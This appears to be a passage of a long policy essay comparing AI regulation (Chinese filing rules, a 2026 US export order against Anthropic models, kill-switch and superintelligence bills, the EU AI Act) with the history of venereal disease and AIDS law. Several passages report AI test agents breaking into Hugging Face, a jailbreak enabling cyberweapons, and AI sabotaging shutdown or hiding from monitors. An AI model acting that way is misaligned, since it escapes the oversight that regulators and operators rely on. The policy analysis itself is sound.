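China already requires something close to a licence for public chatbots. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, a company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. It submits its own assessment and its test questions, officials test the model, and the national regulator makes the final decision. A company cannot lawfully launch such a service to the public until it has completed this process.

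A technical document of February 2024 set out what companies must test. It listed 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of personal rights. A company needed at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and answer nearly all of a set of permissible ones, so that a company could not pass with a chatbot that refused everything.

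China has since added to these rules. Providers have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and a national standard based on the technical document took effect in November 2025. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state only in general terms to monitoring and assessing AI risks.

China's system shows that an industry can grow under prior approval, since 302 services had completed the national filing by the end of 2024. It provides much weaker evidence about catastrophic risks. Officials can count how often a chatbot refuses a political question, so the system meets the measurement condition for the harms it mainly targets. The 2024 document only advised companies to pay attention to dangers such as biological weapons and models that copy themselves. The Interim Measures also exempt research and any model that a company doesn't offer to the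 public in China, so they don't cover the dangers that a licence to develop would address.

### The American order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the United States used command much more forcefully. Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from wide release because of its advanced hacking capabilities. On 9 June the company released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of Fable 5 and of its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.

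The department did this with an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The department had often used these letters to restrict computer chip sales to China, but this one covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. The department threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

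Anthropic could not reliably distinguish foreign users from American ones, so within hours it disabled both models for all its customers. The order therefore affected many people whom export law does not cover.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when a product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia.

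Lawyers disagreed about whether either ground was enough. Someone who uses a model over the internet receives its answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein considered the order at least plausible on its face, because the weights are a kind of technology and so, arguably, are answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack. But he thought a ban on all foreign access could be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

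David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's case. He said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, that could make a cyberweapon operable. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, officials issued the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused their request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

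Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow jailbreak, which exposed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 before its release and approved it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic and asking the government to lift the restrictions.

On 26 June the department allowed a group of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained under the order. By then a customer with staff in Canada had sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The department ended the whole directive on 30 June, after eighteen days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

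The order showed that a government can get a frontier model switched off within hours if the model runs on the developer's own servers, but not that officials can do so accurately. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on foreign employees might even exclude researchers Anthropic needed to fix the fault.

### Presidential regulation and the risk of favouritism

Critics objected both to the decision and to how the government had made it. Officials who answer to the president chose which model was too dangerous, by what standard and for how long, using a law Congress had written for other purposes. This amounts to regulation by the president, and a president with this power can use it against a company he dislikes.

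There were reasons to suspect this had happened. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national-security blacklist. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said events kept proving that the Pentagon was right to expel Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) contrasts the order with the administration's earlier boasts about removing restrictions on AI.

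This does not prove that the order was a punishment. If Sacks's account is accurate, officials had a serious reason to act and had given Anthropic a chance to act first. But the government did not publish the order or explain it when it took effect, so outsiders had no stated standard to judge it by. The protection that *Jacobson* offered against arbitrary orders does little to help a company that has to shut down its product on a Friday evening and challenge the order afterwards.

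Supporters of command reply that the episode shows the need for a proper law. LawAI, a research institute, argues that even if the decision was justified, the government had to improvise with powers designed for other things and gave the company no due process. Shortly before the letter arrived, Amodei had similarly argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. A law could require published criteria, independent evidence and a quick appeal, but some abuse would still be possible because officials would have to decide when the criteria were met.

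### The AI Kill Switch Act

Several members of Congress have proposed powers of this kind. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict AI development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a narrower House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on 23 July.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Such a company would have to be able to stop the system running, cut off particular users and shut it down completely. It would have fifteen days to report a "covered incident", a term that includes any of the following, as long as it happens outside structured testing:

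- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the system conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

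After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the weights and records and warn its users where practicable. The department would verify that the company had obeyed, and the secretary would have to report to Congress. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The request would not suspend the order, and would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. A company that defied an order could face penalties of $20 million a day.

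These rules address part of the complaint about the June order. Congress would learn the reasons for an order, and a court could review them. The secretary could also issue an order only after an incident. A jailbreak that a tester demonstrated without causing damage would probably not qualify, so the bill might not have allowed the June order.

But waiting for an incident makes the power less useful for prevention. The bill followed a breach in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it. A shutdown order also could not recall weights that a developer had already published.

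Other parts of the bill are broad. A chatbot that misunderstood an instruction could count as pursuing an unintended goal, and the bill sets no minimum level of harm for that trigger. The department would have to settle such details through rules, and would revise the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. That would help the law keep up with the technology but leave important choices to the administration in office. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* raises the same concern, noting that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch.

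Supporters quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu say that no current law guarantees that the biggest developers can shut down their systems. They also argue that companies able to stop their agents will win customers in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. In late November the bill was still in committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, hoped to pass it before the session ended.

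### Bans on superintelligence and self-improving AI

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, proposes up to twenty years in prison for people who break the ban or the pause. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and the United States would seek agreements to prevent anyone else from building one.

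Under a ban, officials would not have to weigh each superintelligent system's risks against its benefits, as they would when approving systems, but they would still have to decide which systems are superintelligent. The summary's first definition covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Existing models exceed most people at many tasks, and the definition sets no minimum number. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model that the company's president thought might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The ban might therefore apply to a product already on sale.

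The alternative definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government. This definition is closer to what the sponsors fear but harder to test, because nobody could safely let a system demonstrate that ability.

Vagueness is a general problem for command regulation. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition of frontier AI was too imprecise to use in a law. The usual remedy is to let an agency set measurable thresholds and revise them. A company can check in advance whether it meets the Kill Switch Act's cost and revenue thresholds, but these measure size rather than danger, so a cheap model that could help design a pathogen would fall outside them. A criminal law with a twenty-year sentence needs clearer boundaries than a reporting duty, because researchers must be able to tell whether their work is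 a crime.

Sanders and Casar had not formally introduced their bill as of 16 September, according to WLRN, although some outlets had reported otherwise. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, against superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual members rarely become law there.

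At the end of September, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced the Human Control Over AI Act (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Until the federal government had safeguards in place, the bill would ban AI that can improve itself and change its objectives without human input. A new agency would write and enforce the rules. Developers could face criminal penalties if they disabled safeguards, logging or shutdown mechanisms, or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. Khanna had not yet introduced the bill when he announced it. Its final text would have to specify how much human input exempts a system from the ban, because otherwise a company could comply by having an employee approve changes that nobody had understood.

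### Whether regulators can know enough

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, rejects federal rules partly because he considers Congress "obviously less qualified" than the companies to understand the technology. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* quotes him as hoping any safeguards will be voluntary. Khanna replies that technology companies use jargon to confuse politicians and rely on their ignorance. His bill would place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory, and they would report directly to the new agency.

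A regulator that depends on AI companies for expertise may come to serve their interests, a problem known as regulatory capture. To reduce this risk, Anderljung and colleagues recommend paying for expert staff, consulting independent specialists and making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry. These measures cost money and take time, and the state would compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world.

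Johnson's objection is weaker than it sounds because Congress would not examine the models itself. Frances Kelsey knew less about thalidomide than its seller did, but she could still see the gaps in the seller's evidence and demand more. An AI regulator could do the same wherever experts agree on what good evidence looks like. They do not yet agree for the most serious risks, and the companies' greater knowledge does not supply the missing standard.

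## Rights in public health: venereal disease and AIDS

Doctors trying to control sexually transmitted disease depend on infected people to come forward, much as AI regulators depend on developers for information. Many infections have no visible signs, and people who fear punishment can stay away from the clinic. Campaigners first used rights to limit what the state could do to patients. In the 1980s, many health officials came to see patients' rights as a way to prevent infection too.

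### What the Contagious Diseases Acts allowed

In the early 1860s venereal disease caused about a third of the sickness in the British army. *Mill on Liberty and on the Contagious Diseases Acts*, a chapter by the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, describes wide concern about the health of the armed forces' roughly 270,000 men. Parliament responded with three Contagious Diseases Acts, in 1864, 1866 and 1869. The first covered 11 ports and garrison towns in southern England and Ireland and let a hospital hold an infected woman for up to three months, according to the Museum of Health Care's *Prostitution Regulation and Public Health*. The later Acts added towns and raised the maximum to nine months.

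The Acts applied to "common prostitutes" but did not define the term, so the police decided whom to suspect. A suspect could sign a "voluntary submission", which committed her to regular internal examinations. If she refused, the police could take her before a magistrate, who decided without a jury whether she was a prostitute and could order the examinations. A woman who still refused to be examined risked three months in prison, or six after 1869, according to the Health Foundation. If the doctor found disease, she went to a lock hospital, which treated venereal patients, and could not leave until the staff declared her cured or the maximum term ran out. Sievenpiper, in *Policing the Prostitute*, adds that later versions of the law let a hospital hold a woman for up to five days before the surgeon had examined her properly.

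The Acts did not require anyone to examine the men. In a May 1870 debate recorded in Hansard, an MP read out a magazine article that mocked Parliament as the "protector of men from the baneful physical consequences of their own profligacy".

The medical case was also weak. Doctors had no blood test for syphilis until 1906, and the usual treatment, mercury, did not reliably cure it. A woman who passed her examination could therefore still be infectious. Supporters pointed to a fall in syphilitic sores among soldiers in the protected towns, though rates in the army had begun to fall before the Acts. Taylor, in *The Contagious Diseases Acts (Women) from a sanitary point of view* (1870), told the Medical Society of London that the Acts failed to curb venereal disease and made its most serious forms more common.

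### Butler's campaign and Mill's evidence

Josephine Butler, who had worked with destitute women in Liverpool, led the Ladies' National Association for the Repeal of the Contagious Diseases Acts, founded in 1869. She called the examinations "medical rape", according to UNC's *The British Contagious Diseases Acts (1864, 1866, and 1869)*. In an 1871 speech, reproduced in Speaking While Female's *On the Contagious Diseases Acts*, she described the system as the worst of the immoral institutions of France, which had long registered and inspected prostitutes. Her supporters argued that the Acts denied women the ordinary protections of English law and punished one sex for something both did. They campaigned at by-elections, and between 1870 and 1885 opponents sent Parliament petitions with more than 2.5 million signatures.

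The government appointed a royal commission to calm the protests. *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXI* reprints the evidence Mill gave the commission in May 1871. He said the Acts took away the security of personal liberty, intentionally from prostitutes and incidentally from all women, since the police might suspect any of them. When the chairman replied that the commission had found no abuse by the police, Mill answered that if a power is easy to abuse, legislators should presume someone will abuse it, because early precautions tend to slacken.

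Mill also believed the Acts targeted the wrong person. He thought the strongest argument for them was the protection of wives and children, who had not chosen any risk. But a prostitute could infect only a man who had knowingly sought her out, and it was the man who then infected his family. Mill proposed that such a husband should pay heavy damages and that his wife should be entitled to a divorce. He did not want the police to watch brothels, but said that if they did, they should have the men examined too. McGlynn recounts in *John Stuart Mill on Prostitution* that this suggestion astonished the commissioners, who were all men. Their report rejected any comparison between the sexes, arguing that the women acted for gain and the men from "a natural impulse".

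Mill's practical argument, which AIDS workers would later repeat, was that many women in countries with similar laws hated the examinations so much that they avoided registration and worked in secret, where no doctor could reach them. He admitted that he had not studied in detail how the British Acts worked. One commissioner said there was strong evidence from one large town that child prostitution had almost disappeared since the Acts began. Mill distrusted the figures but said he would oppose the Acts even if they were accurate.

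Part of Mill's case had little to do with liberty. He did not think that holding a woman in hospital until she was cured violated her freedom if she had freely agreed to it in advance, but he still objected to the state making prostitution safer. He thought government could help treat the disease once someone had caught it, as it would any other. This principle implies that the state should not hand out condoms or clean needles, which became central to AIDS prevention.

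Parliament suspended the compulsory examinations in 1883 and repealed the Acts in 1886. Venereal disease among soldiers in Britain fell steeply over the next 25 years, so the army evidently did not need the Acts to become healthier. In 1916 the government began to fund free, confidential and voluntary clinics. Britain still relied on this system when AIDS arrived. The historian Peter Baldwin argues that such inherited practices help explain why countries responded to AIDS so differently.

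### Mann's argument against coercion

American doctors reported the first cases of AIDS in 1981. HIV, the virus that causes it, spreads through sex and blood and from mother to child, and an infected person may feel well for ten years. A blood test became available in 1985, but doctors had no drug against the virus until 1987 and no lasting treatment until 1996. Someone who tested positive in the 1980s therefore gained little medically and might lose a job, a home or health insurance.

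Jonathan Mann, an American epidemiologist who had run an AIDS research project in Zaire, became the first head of the World Health Organization's AIDS programme in 1986. He argued that discrimination against infected people also endangered the uninfected. Without a vaccine or a cure, he reasoned, prevention depended on what people did in private, which officials could neither watch nor control. People would be more likely to protect themselves and their partners if they had information, testing and support from services they trusted. If a positive test led to dismissal or detention, those most likely to be infected would have the most reason to avoid testing, and doctors would lose contact with them. Everyone else might wrongly believe that the state had isolated the danger and take fewer precautions.

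When public clinics in Oregon let people take the HIV test without giving their names, demand rose by about half overall and more than doubled among gay and bisexual men. But when several American states began recording infections by name in the 1990s, researchers found little effect on the use of public testing. Fear of being identified certainly kept some people away, but how many probably depended on what they expected officials to do with the result.

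Mann's view soon became international policy. In May 1988 the World Health Assembly, which governs the WHO, urged member states to protect infected people from discrimination in employment, travel and services. Mann resigned in 1990 after disputes with the WHO's director-general, and later argued that rights violations were themselves a cause of infection. For example, a wife who would lose her home and children in a divorce may be unable to refuse sex or insist on a condom, however much she knows about HIV.

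In 1998 the UN's human rights office and its joint AIDS programme, UNAIDS, published the *International Guidelines on HIV/AIDS and Human Rights*. Under the guidelines, governments should require informed consent before an HIV test unless a court authorises an exception. They should not detain people on the basis of HIV status alone, and they should have laws against discrimination. The guidelines do not bind governments, but campaigners and courts can cite them.

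### The Siracusa tests, applied to premarital testing

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, allows states to restrict some rights to protect public health. Governments could stretch that permission to cover almost anything. Thirty-one experts in international law met in Siracusa, Sicily, in the spring of 1984 to agree on how to interpret such clauses, according to the *Siracusa Principles*, published by the AAICJ, the American jurists' association that organised the work.

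The text they produced, the United Nations Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions in the International Covenant* (1985), requires a restriction to pass these tests:

- **Lawful:** a clear, accessible and general law provides for it, and officials do not apply it arbitrarily or in a discriminatory way.
- **Necessary:** it pursues a legitimate aim and answers a pressing public or social need, judged on objective grounds.
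- **Proportionate:** the burden it imposes is in proportion to the aim.
- **Least restrictive:** no milder measure would achieve the purpose.

The state must justify a restriction on rights, and people must be able to challenge its abuse. This reverses the burden of proof used in approval regulation. Some protections, including the ban on medical experiments without consent, hold even in an emergency.

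The tests can be applied to an Illinois law that, from January 1988, required couples to have an HIV test before they could marry. The United States had not yet ratified the covenant, so the Principles serve here only as a standard for judging the law. The law was clear and general, and protecting spouses and future children was a legitimate aim.

The Illinois law did badly on the other criteria. In the first six months, laboratories found 8 infections among 70,846 applicants for marriage licences, at an estimated cost of $312,000 per infection found. The groups at highest risk at the time were gay men, who could not marry each other, and people who injected drugs. The number of marriage licences issued in Illinois fell by more than a fifth, while more of its residents married in neighbouring states. The state could have found more infections, with less intrusion, by offering voluntary tests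 where HIV was common. It repealed the law in 1989.

The Principles are harder to apply when a threat is new. In a national emergency, they forbid exceptional measures taken "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". In 1983 doctors did not know how many people were infected or how many of those would become ill. A government in that position might have to act before it could prove that its measures were necessary, and the Principles do not specify how much evidence would be enough.

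### Cuba's sanatoria

Cuba took a far more coercive approach. The government tested millions of people for HIV, starting with those who had returned from abroad, and in 1986 began sending everyone who tested positive to a sanatorium. Officials did not have to show that a person was likely to infect others. Residents kept their salaries and received good food and medical care, but at first they could go out only with an escort. The government loosened the rules in 1989, and from 1993 residents could choose to live at home after a period of education and assessment.

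By 1993 Cuba had found fewer than a thousand HIV infections among about 11 million people. UNAIDS estimated that in 2007 about 0.1 per cent of adults in Cuba had HIV, compared with 1.1 per cent in the Dominican Republic, 1.6 per cent in Jamaica and 2.2 per cent in Haiti. The rate was 0.6 per cent in the United States and about 0.2 per cent in Britain and Australia, which relied mainly on voluntary testing.

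Cuba avoided the epidemics its neighbours suffered, as defenders of its sanatoria point out, but the sanatoria were only one of many differences between Cuba and those countries. HIV reached Haiti years before it reached Cuba. Cuba had little injecting drug use and, in the 1980s, few foreign visitors. In 1983 it stopped importing blood products, which infected thousands of people with haemophilia elsewhere. It also had free health care and traced the sexual partners of people with HIV, neither of which requires confinement.

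New infections in Cuba rose in the late 1990s, after living in the sanatoriums had become optional, but tourism was growing quickly in the same years, so the timing doesn't show whether the policy change caused the rise. Even then, the share of adults infected remained very low. The low rates in Britain and Australia suggest that a country could contain HIV without locking people up, though they cannot show what would have happened in Cuba.

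Confinement also had an unintended effect during the severe shortages of the early 1990s, when some young Cubans reportedly infected themselves with HIV on purpose, partly because the sanatoria offered food and refuge. Many of them were punks whom the police had harassed.

### The nevirapine case

The rights discussed so far limited what the state could do, but a right can also require the state to act. South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right of access to health care and obliges the state to take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to realise that right progressively. In August 2001 the Treatment Action Campaign, an AIDS activist group, and its allies went to court to enforce this right.

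The government estimated that about 70,000 South African children a year were catching HIV from their mothers. Nevirapine, an antiretroviral drug, reduced the risk of transmission at birth. The mother took one tablet when labour began, and the baby received a few drops within 72 hours. The manufacturer had offered to supply it free for five years, but the government confined it to two research sites in each province, which served about a tenth of public-sector births. Doctors at other public hospitals could not prescribe it, although private doctors could. President Thabo Mbeki had publicly questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, but government lawyers did not make that argument in court.

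They gave four reasons for the restriction: breastfeeding might infect babies whom the drug had protected, the virus might become resistant, the drug might be unsafe, and most hospitals lacked the staff and money for the full programme of counselling, testing and formula milk.

In *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign (No 2)* (2002), South Africa's Constitutional Court unanimously rejected these reasons. The evidence showed that nevirapine would save many babies even if their mothers breastfed. The risk of resistance was small compared with the risk of a child's death. The country's medicines regulator had approved the drug for this use, and the government was already giving it to thousands of mothers. A shortage of staff might justify delay in extending the full programme, but it did not justify withholding a free drug from hospitals that could already test and counsel women.

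The court ordered the government to lift the restriction without delay, let doctors prescribe the drug where facilities existed, and take reasonable steps to extend testing and counselling. It refused to rule that everyone could immediately demand a minimum level of care, because judges are poorly placed to decide how to spend public money. In an earlier case, it had rejected a chronically ill man's claim to kidney dialysis. The right was therefore strongest where treatment was cheap and the state had poor reasons for withholding it.

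The litigation had begun to change policy before the judgment. By the time of the appeal, three provinces had announced wider programmes, and the government had raised its yearly AIDS budget from 350 million to 1 billion rand. But the judges chose not to supervise the government's compliance, and one province moved so slowly that the campaigners went back to court. Later research gave some support to the government's worry about resistance by showing that a single dose could make nevirapine less effective if the mother needed it again soon afterwards. The court's order had left officials free to adopt a better method, and the WHO later recommended combinations of drugs.

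### The dispute over AIDS exceptionalism

In 1991 Ronald Bayer, an American scholar of public health ethics, called the practice of treating AIDS differently from other infections "HIV exceptionalism". American doctors routinely tested pregnant women for syphilis, reported cases to health departments and helped trace partners. But many states required separate written consent and counselling before an HIV test, and some long refused to record names. Critics said that officials had given up proven methods under pressure from activists, whose movement also changed how the FDA approved drugs, and that this harmed people who never learned they were infected.

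From 1988 to 1995, American health officials measured the HIV epidemic by testing newborns' blood with the names removed. A positive result meant that the mother had HIV, but nobody could tell her. The practice became very hard to defend in 1994, when a trial showed that giving AZT to mothers during pregnancy and labour, and then to their babies, cut transmission by about two-thirds. Under a 1996 New York law, hospitals tested newborns and told the mothers the results, with or without the mothers' consent.

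The arrival of effective treatment in 1996 strengthened the critics' case for adults as well. The epidemiologist Kevin De Cock and colleagues argued in 2002 that in Africa, where most people with HIV did not know they had it, the emphasis on individual consent had detracted from public health and social justice. Botswana began routine testing in 2004. In 2006 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended testing patients aged 13 to 64 unless they declined, without a separate consent form. The agency estimated that about a quarter of Americans with HIV did not know they had it. In 2007 the WHO and UNAIDS recommended that health workers in countries with widespread epidemics offer the test to all their patients.

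Defenders of the earlier policy reply that it suited the facts of the 1980s, when a test exposed people to serious harm and could not lead to effective treatment. Better drugs changed the balance of benefit and harm, so routine testing in 2006 can meet the Siracusa requirements of necessity and proportion even if compulsory testing in 1988 did not. Patients can also refuse a routine test, whereas women under the Contagious Diseases Acts risked prison if they refused examination. This reply is persuasive about the early years, but it does not justify the delay in changing the rules once treatment worked.

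The remaining worry is whether patients can really say no to a doctor. In a 2004 survey of 1,268 adults in Botswana, 81 per cent strongly favoured routine testing, but 43 per cent thought it would make some people avoid the doctor, as Mann had feared. At antenatal clinics in one city, the share of women tested rose from about 75 to 90 per cent. Botswana had begun providing free treatment in 2002, which gave people a reason to want the result.

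## Rights-based regulation of AI: the EU AI Act and similar laws

When software flags a benefit claim as suspicious, the claimant may not know that software was involved, and so may have no chance to object to its use, whereas a patient offered an HIV test can refuse it. During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly by using a risk model that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Many parents went into debt to repay money they had been entitled to, and struggled to find out what they were accused of doing wrong. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

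Supporters of rights-based regulation argue that some uses of AI wrong people whatever benefits they bring. A model that penalised foreigners might save the treasury money, but the saving would not justify treating an innocent family as suspects because of their passports. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called rights "trumps" because they can defeat a policy that would leave society better off overall. The people affected also need legal standing to bring a complaint or a case, because a regulator may miss the problem, and in the Dutch affair the state itself was at fault. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisations' federation, adds that people cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they don't know why an algorithm made it.

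The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the best-known example of rights-based AI regulation. It applies to AI that companies sell or use in the EU, wherever they are based. Most of its duties fall on providers, which develop a system or model and put it on the market, and on deployers, the organisations that use it.

### Banned practices

Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned AI practices that "inherently violate fundamental rights and Union values", according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Nobody may sell or use AI that manipulates people, or exploits vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour and then treats them badly in an unrelated setting. Companies may not build facial recognition databases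 by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet, or use AI to infer the emotions of employees or pupils. Police may not use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile of that person.

The EU AI Act's list of banned practices grew while legislators negotiated. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed banning manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, some social scoring and some live facial recognition by police. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the bans on emotion recognition, face databases and individual crime prediction were added later. It credits campaign groups such as Access Now and EDRi with an important role in protecting fundamental rights.

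Several bans have exceptions. An employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition to look for a kidnapped child, prevent a terrorist attack or find a suspect in certain serious crimes, normally with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. These exceptions are reasonable, but they show that legislators weighed benefits against rights even in the part of the Act that comes closest to treating rights as trumps, in Dworkin's sense.

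Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI that produces child sexual abuse material, and AI that produces realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent. According to *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a guide by the law firm William Fry, a provider breaks the law only if its system is intended to produce such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical changes and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Contract terms that forbid misuse would probably not be enough. The law therefore obliges makers of general image generators to filter their products, rather than leaving victims to pursue each user who makes a picture.

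Breaking any of the bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Duties for high-risk systems

Other uses are lawful but carry extra duties. The Act classes a system as high-risk if it serves certain purposes in fields such as recruitment, education, credit, law enforcement, migration and the courts, or if it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its data, keep technical records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Most providers of systems in the listed fields can certify their own compliance. A company that sells recruitment software therefore faces much more detailed rules than one making a voluntary promise but, unlike a drug company, does not have to wait for an agency's approval.

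Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services such as education or housing, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment must describe how the organisation will use the system, which groups it may affect and how it may harm them. It must also explain who will oversee the system and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority.

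The Dutch tax office would have found the risk to foreign parents harder to ignore if it had written down how its model might harm them. But under Article 27 the deployer assesses itself, and it does not have to consult those parents or get approval before proceeding. The article also does not cover many private employers, even though their recruitment software can be high-risk.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for the listed fields, which were due in August 2026, and those for products, which were due in August 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Legislators explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow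 to set up their authorities. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, which gives companies some incentive to launch early. But such systems must comply by August 2030 if they are for public authorities.

### Complaints, explanations and compensation

Anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act may complain to the national supervisory authority, even if they are not the victim (*Article 85*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). The authority must take complaints into account in its work, which is weaker than a duty to investigate each one. People can also enforce the new bans on sexual imagery directly in court, according to the Commission statement reported by The Brussels Times (2026), and consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches of the Act.

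A person can also ask for an explanation when a deployer relies on a high-risk system to make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. The right applies only if the person considers that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Article 86* of the Act requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Omnibus did not postpone this right, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the right before December 2027.

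Europeans have a similar right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. An Austrian woman used it after a mobile phone company refused her a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to learn which of her data the process had used and how, in terms she could understand, and that a complicated formula was not enough. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that the AI Act's right may add little in practice because it covers only high-risk systems and applies only where no other EU law gives the same right. The AI Act's right should still help when a human official makes the final decision on a computer's advice, since the GDPR right mainly concerns fully automated decisions.

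The right to an explanation does not entitle anyone to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate law to help victims prove that AI had harmed them, but dropped it in 2025. A revised directive on defective products, which countries had to put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so a job applicant who suffers discrimination would have to rely on other laws.

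### The chapter on general-purpose models

The Act regulates frontier AI mainly through a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which legislators added late in the process. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties.

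Systemic risk means a danger that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely, seriously affecting health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's reporting order. The provider must notify the Commission, but can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, which partly answers the objection that computation is a poor measure of danger.

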